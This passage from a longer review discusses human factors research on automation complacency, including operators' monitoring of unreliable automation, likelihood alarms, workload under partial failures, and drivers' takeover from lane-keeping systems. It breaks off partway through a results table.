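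Some evidence suggests that people easily overlook small automation errors while doing other work. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave people three tasks on one screen: keeping a target centered with a joystick, watching four gauges for abnormal readings, and keeping fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off. Three groups of six people each had one of these tasks automated for ten minutes at a time. The software sometimes let the target drift slowly, responded late to a gauge or switched a pump off late. People reported noticing 50% of the drifts, 40% of the late gauge responses and 25% of the late pump changes. The experimenters did not ask about these errors after every block, to avoid prompting people to look for them, so the figures partly reflect memory.

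### The complacency experiment

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) used the same three tasks to test how well people detect complete failures. Participants did the joystick and fuel tasks by hand while automation handled the gauges. The team's 1992 report gives the details for 24 people.

A gauge's pointer moved out of its normal range sixteen times in each ten-minute block. Usually a red light came on and the automation corrected the reading within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the gauge reset itself. The malfunctions occurred at unpredictable times.

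The reliability schedules were the ones in Bagheri and Jamieson's later experiment. Half of the participants had constant reliability, with either two failures in every block (87.5% reliability) or seven (56.25%). For the other half, reliability alternated between these two levels. "Constant" here refers to the failure rate, unlike the constant errors in the pump experiments. The size of the error never varied, because the automation either corrected a gauge or did nothing. Participants with constant reliability had no better idea than the others of when the next failure would come.

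The groups caught about the same share of failures at first. From the second block on, people whose automation varied in reliability caught significantly more, and after the fourth block they caught over 80%. People whose automation had constant reliability continued to catch far fewer, with no significant difference between high and low reliability.

In the last 20 minutes, the automation stopped correcting malfunctions, and participants had to catch all 16 in each block themselves. Those who had worked with constant reliability improved but still did worse than the others. Both groups had done about equally well when they monitored the gauges by hand during practice, so being able to catch malfunctions did not ensure that participants watched for them once they thought the automation was doing it.

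Parasuraman and colleagues explained the result with Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which people form a view of something when they first meet it and never reconsider because nothing seems to change. Automation that keeps failing at the same rate gives people little reason to revise their view. This would explain the surprising finding that constantly poor automation produced as much neglect as constantly good automation. But only six people used each kind, too few to show that reliability makes no difference. In Bagheri and Jamieson's later experiment, the group with constantly high reliability caught the smallest share of failures.

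### With one task, or with very few failures

Operators neglected the gauges only when they had other work. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when the gauges were the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied, so the failures were easy enough to see when people were looking.

In a 1997 follow-up, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the center of the screen, but people using automation with a constant 87.5% reliability still monitored poorly. People using automation with variable reliability did not. Prinzel (2002) describes the study in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*. Professional experience does not seem to prevent complacency either. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, cite research that observed it in experts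 as well as novices.

An automation failure rate of 12.5% is also much higher than most pilots would tolerate. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, describe an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo that included more realistic rates. People flew a simulated aircraft by hand while an automated system that was 87, 98 or 99.7% reliable monitored other displays. The more reliable the system, the fewer of its failures people caught and the longer they took to respond. They did not improve over three sessions of about 100 minutes each.

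In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of 73 people who monitored three search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, a miss and a false alarm. Only 34% of people correctly identified the miss, but 67% identified the false alarm. A miss is harder to notice because it looks just like normal operation, whereas a false alarm gives the operator something to check. People who overlooked the errors ended up trusting the system more.

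People may catch a smaller share of a reliable system's failures, but person and machine together do better as the system's reliability rises. Suppose 1,000 malfunctions occur. If the system corrects 99.7% of them, the operator can miss at most three. If it corrects 87%, 130 remain, and an operator who catches nine in ten of those still misses 13. Onnasch and colleagues report that Wickens and Dixon, who combined 22 studies in 2007, generally found this pattern.

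### Whether a missed failure shows complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to judging operators by the failures they miss. An operator who checks the automation at the best possible interval will still miss failures that come and go between checks. To call someone complacent, researchers need a standard for how often that person should have checked. Merritt and colleagues add that inferring complacency from missed failures is partly circular if complacency is then used to explain those same failures.

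The objection is strong for the gauge experiment because each failure lasted only ten seconds. A participant would have to look at the gauges every ten seconds to catch every failure, and would catch only a third of them by looking every 30 seconds. About one look in 30 would find a failure with the more reliable automation, and about one in nine with the less reliable automation. The experimenters had also told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks while supervising the gauges. Someone following that instruction could reasonably accept missing some failures.

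The ten-second limit also changes the best strategy. Looks at least ten seconds apart all have the same chance of finding a failure, so they are equally valuable. The operator should therefore look every ten seconds if a look is worthwhile, and otherwise never look. The best interval is then the same over a wide range of reliabilities, whereas in the earlier model it lengthens as failures become rarer.

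*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* also concluded that, in a flight simulation of this type, the best way to sample does not depend on the automation's reliability. Its model, applied to existing data, showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others. Complacency was probably not the reason, because they became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made them less so.

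The 1992 report partly answers the objection. Participants whose automation varied in reliability caught more failures without doing significantly worse at the joystick and fuel tasks. If their extra checks did not hurt those tasks at all, the other participants checked the automation too seldom by any standard. But with 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small drop in performance.

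Departures from the best strategy can also matter less than they seem to. In the sampling model, an operator who looks every 4 minutes when every 2 would be best has a total loss only 25% higher. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* reports that people gave equal attention to three displays, and interprets this as a sign that people by default trust a system as a whole instead of judging each display. If errors on all three displays are equally harmful, the model recommends about 2.4 looks at the 70% reliable display for each look at the 95% reliable one. But an operator who looks at all three equally often, at the best common interval, has a total loss only about 6% higher, so people may have had little reason to learn to divide their attention unequally.

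### What eye movements and clicks add

Eye tracking partly addresses the objection, because researchers can measure where people look separately from whether they catch failures. Merritt and colleagues summarize several eye-tracking studies in which people who missed failures had looked less at the automated task. They conclude that complacency is mainly a shift of attention toward manual work.

Trust seems to be part of the reason for the shift. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, combined three experiments and found that people looked less often at automation whose performance they trusted more. Trust in how the automation worked, or in why its designers built it, showed no such relationship. Similarly, in *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025), drivers with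 higher trust looked longer and more often at displays inside the car, especially around a tablet.

With the near-perfect system, people who caught the false alarm had a more complex pattern of looking in the two minutes around it. That period includes the minute after the error, so noticing something odd may have made people look around more, rather than looking around more having helped them notice it. Sibley and colleagues also found that people who caught the errors looked longer at the center feed and returned to it more often.

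Comparing what someone checked with what they should have checked helps show whether they looked often enough, which an eye tracker alone can't do. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey made this comparison in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. Their participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. To see a tank level or a gas flow, participants had to click on it, and the reading disappeared after ten seconds. The log therefore showed which of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis each person had opened.

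Near the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of participants carried out the wrong repair. On earlier faults, when the aid was right, these participants had opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who caught the error. But too little checking can't explain the mistake for one in five of those who followed the wrong diagnosis, because they had just opened every reading they needed to disprove it.

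Questionnaires are cheaper but measure attention less directly. Most researchers use a scale from 1993 that mainly measures trust in particular technologies, some of them now obsolete. Merritt and colleagues wrote new items about monitoring automation when busy and tested them online with 475 people. Agreement with these items predicted how often people said they would check the automation in imagined situations (a correlation of 0.42 in size), but was not significantly related to scores on the old scale. These results don't show whether the new items also predict what people do at a console.

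### When an unreliable alarm takes more attention than none

Most research on complacency concerns operators who monitor too little. Very unreliable automation can make operators monitor more, because those who no longer trust it have to watch the process as well as the alarm.

Alarm researchers call responding to an alarm compliance, and getting on with other work while it is silent reliance. Misses mainly weaken reliance.

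Onnasch and colleagues tested this with 65 students and a newer version of the gauge task. Some students had no alarm, and the others had one that gave no false alarms but missed five, four, two or one of every 16 malfunctions. Every alarm improved detection compared with no alarm, and the most reliable one improved it most. With the least reliable alarm (68.75%), however, the students put more effort into watching and did relatively worse at one of their other tasks, which their detection rate alone would not have shown.

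Even less reliable alarms can harm performance on the task they support. Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Wickens and others in which people controlled uncrewed aircraft with an alarm that was only 60% reliable. When the alarm's errors were misses, people looked at the task it supported more than people with no alarm did, yet performed worse at it. The 22 studies that Wickens and Dixon combined suggest that automation is worse than none when its reliability falls below about 70%, with a margin of uncertainty from 65 to 75%.

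That threshold probably moves with error size. In the sampling model, failure rate and harm matter only through their product, λ*c*. An aid that makes small errors may therefore need no more watching than one that makes large errors half as often, provided a glance can reveal the small ones.

### The first failure

The automation's first failure after a long run of success is a special case, because the operator has not yet seen how it fails. Prinzel describes an early example from 1980s air traffic research, in which Thackray and Touchstone had people work for two hours with an aid that failed once early and once late. People responded slowly to the first failure and faster to the second.

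*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the effects of two kinds of first automation failure. Participants diagnosed problems in a simulated process with an aid that gave perfect advice for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice. Missing advice made participants slower and somewhat less accurate, while wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

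A partial failure such as weak braking is more like wrong advice than missing advice, because the driver has something to go along with, as in Nilsson and colleagues' experiment. The analogy is limited because weak braking, unlike a wrong diagnosis, doesn't point in the wrong direction.

### Training people by letting the automation fail

To keep operators alert, instructors can make a reliable system fail during training, though no one would do so in service. In the spacecraft experiment, Bahner and colleagues told all participants that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half of the participants, and the experimenters gave feedback so that they knew about both misses. For the others, it worked perfectly throughout training.

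During the 100-minute test, the aid caught the first nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the people who had only been warned about misses, 80% failed to respond before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid later missed another fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. After experiencing one miss, the warned group did about as well as the trained group, but in real operations that first miss could lead to an accident.

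The trained group also checked more while the aid reported no fault, opening 19 readings a minute instead of 14. The extra checking seems a likely explanation, though people who caught the first miss had not checked measurably more than people who overlooked it. With 23 participants in the analysis, that isn't strong evidence against a link between checking and catching the miss. Perhaps the training changed how people interpreted an odd reading as well as how often they looked for one.

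People who had experienced missed alarms in training checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than other participants, and they followed the wrong diagnosis about as often. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper found that experiencing wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses but not watch for missed alarms. In Muir and Moray's pump experiments, however, distrust spread from one function of a component to another. The more cautious assumption is that people learn only about the failures they have experienced, so training should include failures of every important function.

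### When a pattern invites neglect

When automation fails at regular times, an operator who has learned those times can check it only then. The sampling model shows how much this can reduce monitoring, but it is safe only if the automation never fails at other times.

The table compares three ways of checking in the earlier example of a plant whose controller fails during the first 15 minutes of each hour. It covers the case where every failure fits this pattern and the case where one in ten occurs at another time. An operator who checks only during the risky period discovers a failure outside it only when the next risky period begins, after 22.5 minutes on average.

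| How the operator checks | Cost per minute if all failures fit the pattern | Cost per minute if one in ten does not |
|---|---|---|
| Every 2 minutes all the time | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Every minute in the risky quarter, never otherwise | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Every minute in the risky quarter, every 5.5 minutes otherwise | 0.64 | 0.75 |

When one case in ten is an exception to the pattern, an operator who relies entirely on the pattern does worse than one who has never noticed it. The two do equally well at about one exception in 22. Checking occasionally when the pattern predicts no failure lowers performance only slightly if the pattern is perfect, and prevents most of the harm if it isn't. These figures assume that harm continues at the same rate until someone checks, but neglect would do serious harm in any process where damage accumulates.

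People may tend to skip those occasional checks. Masalonis's trained controllers accepted their tool's judgments more readily, which may have saved effort where the tool was reliable, but operators who had stopped looking for exceptions would also accept its judgments more readily.

Variable reliability in the 1993 experiment seems to have had the opposite effect. Like Bagheri and Jamieson's participants, people did not monitor the automation less closely during the blocks when it was more reliable. They acted more as if they knew that its reliability changed than as if they knew when it would change. This may be better for operators who don't know the pattern well.

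### Alarms that signal degrees of likelihood

An alarm, like the confidence display for pilots in icing, can guide the operator from moment to moment. Ordinary alarms either sound or stay silent, and designers usually set them to sound on slight evidence because a missed hazard is worse than a needless alert. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, well over half of the alarms in some air traffic conflict-detection systems may be false. Operators then either ignore alarms, which is dangerous, or check every one, which takes time from their other work.

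In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey compared binary alarms with likelihood alarms, which have several levels that indicate how likely a real problem is. For example, the aid in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* can rate a bag as danger, warning, possible-safe or safe.

A hypothetical example shows how a likelihood alarm could save operators time. Suppose a binary alarm sounds 100 times in a shift, 20 of them for real faults, and each check takes 30 seconds. Checking them all takes 50 minutes. A likelihood alarm might divide the same 100 alerts into 30 red ones, of which 18 are real, and 70 amber ones, of which two are. The operator can check the red alerts in 15 minutes and find 18 of the faults. Checking the amber alerts for the other two would take another 35 minutes, which may or may not be worth it. The operator could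 not make that choice with a binary alarm.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk found that people made the fewest wrong decisions with a four-level likelihood alarm, more with a three-level one and the most with a binary alarm. But in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey gave people a way to check alarms while they did another task, and likelihood alarms had no benefit over binary ones when checking was more demanding. Perhaps people who find checking demanding do less of it whichever alarm they have, which would leave less time for a likelihood alarm to save.

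A likelihood alarm also doesn't show how large an error is. An amber alert could mean an uncertain sign of a burst pipe or of a slow drip, and only the burst pipe justifies dropping other work at once. Because the value of looking depends on both probability and harm, an alarm for graded failures should ideally account for both. Designers could combine them into a single level of urgency, but an operator who saw amber would then not know whether to look for a likely small fault or an unlikely large one.

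## How partial failures affect workload

Two automation failures that happen equally often can create very different amounts of work for the operator. If cruise control brakes too weakly, the driver may have to watch for the fault, judge how much braking is missing, add that amount while the system still runs, and take over completely if that isn't enough. If cruise control doesn't brake at all, the driver doesn't have to judge or supplement its braking, but has to take over every time.

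### Four sources of load

The workload of monitoring automation depends mostly on when errors can occur. The effect of their size is less clear, since small errors do less harm but are harder to see.

An error is hardest to judge when its size varies. An operator who has learned to correct for a constant pump error can keep doing so, but has to judge a changing error each time. A complete failure requires hardly any judgment.

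Correcting a system that is still running can be awkward as well as laborious, because the operator and the automation are both controlling the same process. For example, drivers who shared the steering with faulty automation complained about its resistance. Taking over completely removes that conflict but gives the operator the whole task at once, often with little time to prepare.

The table uses invented figures to show how these loads might add up over an hour with six errors. Each look takes 4 seconds, and the operator looks 60 times an hour if errors can come at any time but only 15 times if they come in known conditions. Judging an error takes 6 seconds if its size is familiar and 30 seconds if it isn't. Correcting an error takes 30 seconds, and taking over takes 2 minutes.

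| Errors | Watching | Judging | Correcting | Taking over | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, same size, known conditions | 1.0 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Small, same size, any time | 4.0 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Small, varying size, any time | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Complete loss, known conditions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 13.0 |
| Complete loss, any time | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 16.0 |

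All five systems are equally reliable, but the last creates more than three times as much work as the first. The order could easily change, since small varying errors would create as much work as complete losses if judging an unfamiliar error took 90 seconds instead of 30. The totals also don't show how the work is spread. A takeover fills two minutes, while small corrections leave gaps for other tasks.

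Laboratory tasks rarely include all four loads. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used the simulated spacecraft from the complacency experiments. Participants check readings, diagnose a fault and order a repair, then control the affected subsystem by hand during the 60 seconds the repair takes. If they order the wrong repair, they have to continue manual control until they find the right one. But they never have to supplement a controller that is still running but working badly, which is the task that distinguishes a partial failure.

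### More automation, less work until it fails

Most workload research has varied how much automation does, not how badly it fails. The degree of automation rises when a machine does more of a given job, or when it chooses and carries out actions as well as gathering and analyzing information. Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students manage the spacecraft's faults by hand or with one of three aids. One aid diagnosed the fault, another also listed the necessary actions, and the most automated one carried them out once the student agreed. The aids improved performance and lowered rated workload. When the students had to work without the aids again, only those who had used the most automated one had trouble.

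In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome, treating outcomes that did not differ significantly as ties. They then used Kendall's tau (τ) to measure how well the two rankings agreed, from +1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

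| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average τ | Published *p* (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while automation works | 16 | +0.51 | < 0.001 |
| Performance after returning to manual control | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

Situation awareness is how well a person knows what is going on and what is likely to happen next.

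The evidence that more automation lowers workload is weaker than commonly believed. Rated workload fell with more automation in six experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The published *p*-value also doesn't match the published *t* of −1.28. With 12 experiments, that *t* gives a one-tailed *p* of about 0.11, which is not significant by any usual standard. In addition, τ doesn't measure how much workload changed, because a small but significant fall produces the same ranking as a large one.

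A single ranking can also hide which jobs the machine took over, and this seems to have mattered more than how many it took over in one of the two experiments where workload rose. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested 30 people on a control task with various divisions of labor. Their workload was lower when the computer chose between options. Performance in normal operation improved most when the computer carried out actions, but people recovered worse from failures if they had been left out of that part.

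Studies of driving give clearer evidence that automation can reduce workload while it works. In the review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), average workload ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 were 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control and 22.7 when the car also steered. Compared with manual driving, drivers completed 12% more tasks on an in-car display with adaptive cruise control and 161% more when the car also steered. However, the highly automated cars in this review did not need constant supervision. Drivers of partly automated cars must keep watching the road, and *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings for these cars, with some studies reporting about as much workload as in manual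 driving. Such averages come mainly from automation that is working, so they provide some evidence about the load of watching but little about the other three kinds of load.

The evidence on recovery from failure is stronger than the evidence on workload, but the meta-analysis measured recovery only after a complete breakdown, when people had to do the whole task by hand. The average τ for recovery was −0.90 in comparisons between aids that analyze information and aids that choose actions. Judging by the published experiment-level results, that average rests on only two experiments, both from Manzey's group in Berlin. These results don't show whether a highly automated system that loses a tenth of its function is harder to manage than a simpler one that loses the same share.

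### Whether the trade-off holds for expert crews

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested this trade-off in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, the nuclear simulator study behind the dispute over what counts as an automation failure. They gave licensed crews different amounts of help from a computerized procedure system. With more help, the crews handled faults no worse and their situation awareness improved, but their workload did not fall.

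Their earlier talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), describes another experiment with automated procedures. Routine work became more efficient with automation (*p* = 0.014), but workload, situation awareness and fault handling did not change. Most participants were engineers who worked alone, so this is weaker evidence about real crews. The talk also lists six studies with professional or military participants in relatively complex settings. None found that workload changed with the degree of automation, though some did not measure workload.

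Wickens and colleagues objected that the 2020 study had no measure of routine performance and that its eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. They also thought it measured the wrong kind of situation awareness, because its questions covered which readings were important, not their current values. The operators' ratings of how much automation had put them out of touch with the process did follow the predicted pattern.

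The objection that a plant valve failed, rather than the automation, matters a good deal for the result on fault handling but much less for workload, because how hard a crew works with a functioning aid doesn't depend on what breaks later. The small number of crews is still a problem, but the null result among experts fits reasonably well with the average laboratory effect, which is hard to tell from zero. Designers have little evidence that more automation will make an expert crew's work feel easier.

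The valve is a flaw in the design, but it also matters for partial failures. Wickens and colleagues accept that a more automated aid could improve fault management if the aid itself doesn't fail. More automation may therefore help the operator's judgment when a system loses one function but can still diagnose, even if it would make a complete takeover harder. Jamieson and Skraaning would draw a broader lesson. In a reply to a different critic, they doubted that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system.

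### Workload before a failure

In an air traffic experiment, Griffiths and colleagues measured workload shortly before each failure, so their data can be used to examine whether busy operators recover worse. Students whose aid resolved conflicts automatically took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the conflicts it missed than students whose aid only highlighted aircraft. Both groups dealt with about the same number of missed conflicts, and workload was not significantly lower in the group with automatic resolution (*p* = 0.08).

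Griffiths and colleagues averaged each student's last two workload ratings before a failure and compared them with that student's usual rating. For every point above the usual rating on the ten-point scale, the odds of resolving the missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. A student who normally resolved 70% of missed conflicts would resolve about 57% when workload was one point higher. A one-point rise in fatigue cut the odds by a factor of 1.40, while a one-point rise in trust raised them by a factor of 1.36.

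Students who generally rated their workload higher than others did were no worse at catching failures. A rise above a person's own usual workload seems to matter more than the usual level, or perhaps people use the scale differently. The finding also needs to be replicated, because the team found no effect of workload in its earlier experiment with 102 students and the more automated aid. Every failure in both experiments was complete, but Griffiths and colleagues point out that operators in real work may not have to return fully to manual control, and they suggest testing more gradual transitions.

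*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) describes a US Army experiment that came closer to studying gradual transitions. Seventeen military aviators each flew four five-minute trials while monitoring gauges, answering radio messages, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any task to automation at any time, which the researchers called delegation. The screen also prompted them to switch automation on when performance dropped too far, and following the prompt counted as compliance. The automation was about 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. During each trial, the aviators rated their workload on a sliding scale.

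Automation improved the aviators' scores by 1.06 points for every additional 10% of the time they used it, but was not associated with lower workload (*p* = 0.957). Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation, so using it did not make the job feel easier. This is plausible, but the aviators chose when to use the automation. If they switched it on when they were busiest, that would hide a real reduction in workload.

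The aviators' choices suggest that workload affects reliance. Workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Delegation depended more on the task. Out of 68 opportunities for each task, the aviators delegated resource management 59 times, tracking 51 times, radio messages 25 times and gauge monitoring 24 times. Neither their trust ratings nor the automation's reliability predicted how much they used it.

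That last result is hard to interpret for graded errors. Ranes and colleagues changed how quickly the automation responded and the limits within which it performed to produce the two levels of reliability. The 70% version may therefore have made more errors, responded later or made larger errors. An aviator might barely notice a slow response to a gauge but have to keep correcting a badly tracked target, and a single reliability figure does not distinguish between the two.

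*Investigating Automation Level and Automation Reliability in Hybrid Automation Systems* (2025) has a similar limitation. It examines how the level and reliability of automation affect people working with it, and neither factor is the size of an error or its predictability.

### How high workload can feed on itself

Workload is both a cause and an effect of how people deal with imperfect automation. Busy operators check less and accept more help, as the aviators did. Unreliable automation then gives them more to monitor and correct. Ranes and colleagues cite research in which high workload increased complacency and falling trust in unreliable automation increased workload.

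This can become a vicious circle if errors take longer to correct the longer they go unnoticed. Suppose a plant controller makes one error every 10 minutes, and each check by the operator takes 6 seconds. Correcting an error takes 1 minute, plus half a minute for every minute it has gone unnoticed. An operator who checks every 2 minutes finds errors after 1 minute on average, and spends 3 minutes an hour on checks and 9 on corrections. If other work leads the operator to check only every 10 minutes, checks take 0.6 minutes an hour and corrections take 21. The operator spends 2.4 fewer minutes on checks but 12 more on corrections.

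If unnoticed errors don't grow, checking less often simply saves time. The gauges in the complacency experiments reset automatically after ten seconds, so a participant who missed a failure had less to do than one who caught it. Low workload in such a task can indicate poor monitoring. Similarly, an operator of a real system may report an easy shift because small errors haven't yet caused trouble.

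High workload doesn't always make unreliable automation more harmful, however. In *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults' Performance* (Textor, 2020), younger and older adults dispatched taxis with help from different degrees of automation. Unreliable automation hurt their performance only when workload was low, and it hurt older adults no more than younger ones. This suggests that busy people don't always rely more on an aid, since its errors should then have done more damage under high workload. Participants may have been too busy to use the aid well even when it was right, so its errors would have lowered their performance less.

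### The 70% threshold

Wickens and Dixon estimated in 2007 that aids below about 70% reliability can be worse than none. They based this estimate only on aids whose users could see all the raw information themselves and knew that the aid could err. The estimate therefore applies to systems that advise or warn, and extending it to a cruise control, which acts by itself, requires a further inference.

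Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, redid the estimate more formally for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies. They put the break-even point at 65% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%, which is too wide to be much use as a design rule. More recently, Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids with 85% and 96% reliability improved people's signal detection, which is consistent with a break-even point anywhere in that range.

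Rein and colleagues also had difficulty applying the threshold to a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. Its reliability was above 65% if they counted the safe pairs of aircraft it correctly ignored, and below 65% if they didn't. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool correctly predicts 50 conflicts, misses 10 and gives 50 false alarms. Without the safe pairs, it is right in 50 of 110 cases, or 45%. Adding 1,000 safe pairs that it correctly ignored makes it right in 1,050 of 1,110 cases, or 95%, although the controller's work is the same.

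Two aids with the same reliability can create different kinds of work. The 60% reliable alarm for uncrewed aircraft that missed faults drew people's eyes from other work. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) describes an equally reliable alarm that tended to give false alerts, and people were slower to turn to the system when it alerted them. Designers can sometimes reduce the total harm to performance by trading one error for the other. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* reports better accuracy and better performance on a second task when false alarms outnumbered misses by four to one.

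A simple formula shows how far error size can move the break-even point. Let *r* be the share of cases in which the aid is right, *e* the harm from one of its errors, and *k* the cost per case of supervising it. Without the aid, the operator does an average of *h* units of harm per case. If the operator follows the aid, it is worth having when:

*(1 − r)e + k < h*, which means *r > 1 − (h − k)/e*

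If *h* is 0.35, *k* is 0.05 and each error does 1 unit of harm, the aid must be right more than 70% of the time. If each error does half as much harm, the threshold falls to 40%. But small errors can be hard work to detect and judge, and if that raises *k* to 0.20, the threshold returns to 70%. It would fall again if the operator had learned to correct the error, because *e* would be close to zero and the correction might take little effort. The percentage of correct cases can't show which of these situations an operator is in.

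### What the workload experiments leave out

None of these workload experiments varied error size alone or how well people could foresee the errors. The 12 experiments with workload ratings in the meta-analysis compared degrees of automation, as did Griffiths and colleagues and the nuclear studies. Ranes and colleagues probably varied error size somewhat, but together with frequency, and they related workload to automation use rather than reliability. The closest test of predictability is the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues in which people chose between uncrewed vehicles. Showing people how the aid reached its advice slightly lowered their workload, but this information helped them check advice they had already received, not predict when it would be wrong.

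The structure of the task therefore leads us to predict that a partial failure makes more work than a complete one, and that a predictable failure makes less work than a random one. The second prediction seems fairly safe, since operators who know when an error will occur and how large it will be should need to check less often and shouldn't have to judge its size. The effect of error size could go either way. Someone who measured only the takeover would probably conclude that small errors are easier, while someone who measured an hour of continual small corrections might conclude the opposite.

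## Taking over control when a failure can be foreseen

A driver who foresees a failure still has to take over in several steps, and foresight may speed up one step without speeding up the next. Suppose a lane-keeping system steers by the white line at the edge of the road. At some intersections the line curves off into a turning lane, and the car follows it. A driver who has learned about this limit must first notice the intersection, then prepare by looking up from any other task and putting their hands on the wheel, and then resume control by steering or switching the system off. If the car has already begun to turn, they must also stabilize it by bringing it back on course without overcorrecting.

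Drivers can fail at any of these steps. A driver may see the intersection coming but keep their hands in their lap, or hold the wheel but still let the car turn. An experiment that records only the moment of takeover can't show at which step the delay arose.

### Ready, but waiting

Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, timed these steps separately for 36 drivers in a simulator at the University of Toronto. None had used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping before. They learned how the systems worked and where they failed, took a quiz on those limits, and experienced both kinds of failure in a practice drive. In the test drives, they followed another car at up to 80 km/h with their hands off the wheel. They could also play a word-matching game on a tablet for what they believed were small payments.

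In one drive, the car followed the edge line into a turning lane at an intersection, as the training had explained it might. A road sign stood 184 meters, or about 8 seconds, before the intersection, and the traffic light and buildings were easy to see in open country. In another drive, the car veered off a straight road with nothing outside the car to indicate a problem.

Drivers without a warning display put their hands on the wheel 1.85 seconds earlier for the intersection than for the malfunction. They also used the word game 36% less in the 30 seconds beforehand. But only 5% of one group and 18% of the other took over before the car began to turn, and Hopkins found no significant difference in takeover time between the two failures.

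*Driver Takeover Performance and Monitoring Behavior with Driving Automation* (DeGuzman, Hopkins and Donmez, 2020) did find a difference. Its 18 drivers, who apparently came from the same experiment, put their hands on the wheel 0.62 seconds sooner at the system's limit and took over 0.51 seconds sooner. The average takeover in Hopkins's data was also about 0.7 seconds sooner at the intersection, so the two analyses disagree less than they seem to. Foresight probably made drivers take over slightly sooner, though usually not soon enough to prevent the failure.

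Eye tracking makes it unlikely that these drivers had overlooked the intersection. Before the failure at the intersection, they spent 11.2% more time looking at the road and 12.7% less time looking at the tablet than before the malfunction.

Hopkins suggests that drivers waited because the failure was harmless. The turning lane was empty, and they knew from practice that they could steer back. Waiting can also be sensible when a limitation causes failures only some of the time. If lane keeping works at nine intersections in ten, a driver who waits with their hands on the wheel has to act at only one of the ten, instead of taking over at all of them to prevent one failure. Waiting is much riskier if the car would turn toward a truck.

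The simulator may also have lengthened the wait. Lane keeping stayed on until the driver pressed a button or turned the wheel by more than 5 degrees, so holding the wheel was not enough to take over. Hopkins thinks some drivers may not have understood this, although they had practiced it. They may have believed they were already in control when the car began to turn.

The experiment does not clearly show whether foresight helps drivers stabilize the car. In the 20 seconds after takeover, steering angles varied by about 1 degree more at the intersection than on the straight road. This could reflect worse control or just the extra steering that an intersection requires. The simulator also produced the two failures in different ways, so they may have pushed the car off course with different force.

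### When a request prompts action

Each driver also repeated both drives with a display on the windshield. Nineteen drivers got a takeover request, with a loud beep and a picture of hands on a steering wheel, 6 seconds before the failure. The other 17 had a reliability display, a column of seven bars that emptied as a failure approached. The table shows the results with and without the displays. Times are averages measured from the start of the failure.

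| Group and failure | Hands on wheel before failure | Took over before failure | Average takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request group, intersection, no display | 21% | 5% | 0.8 s after |
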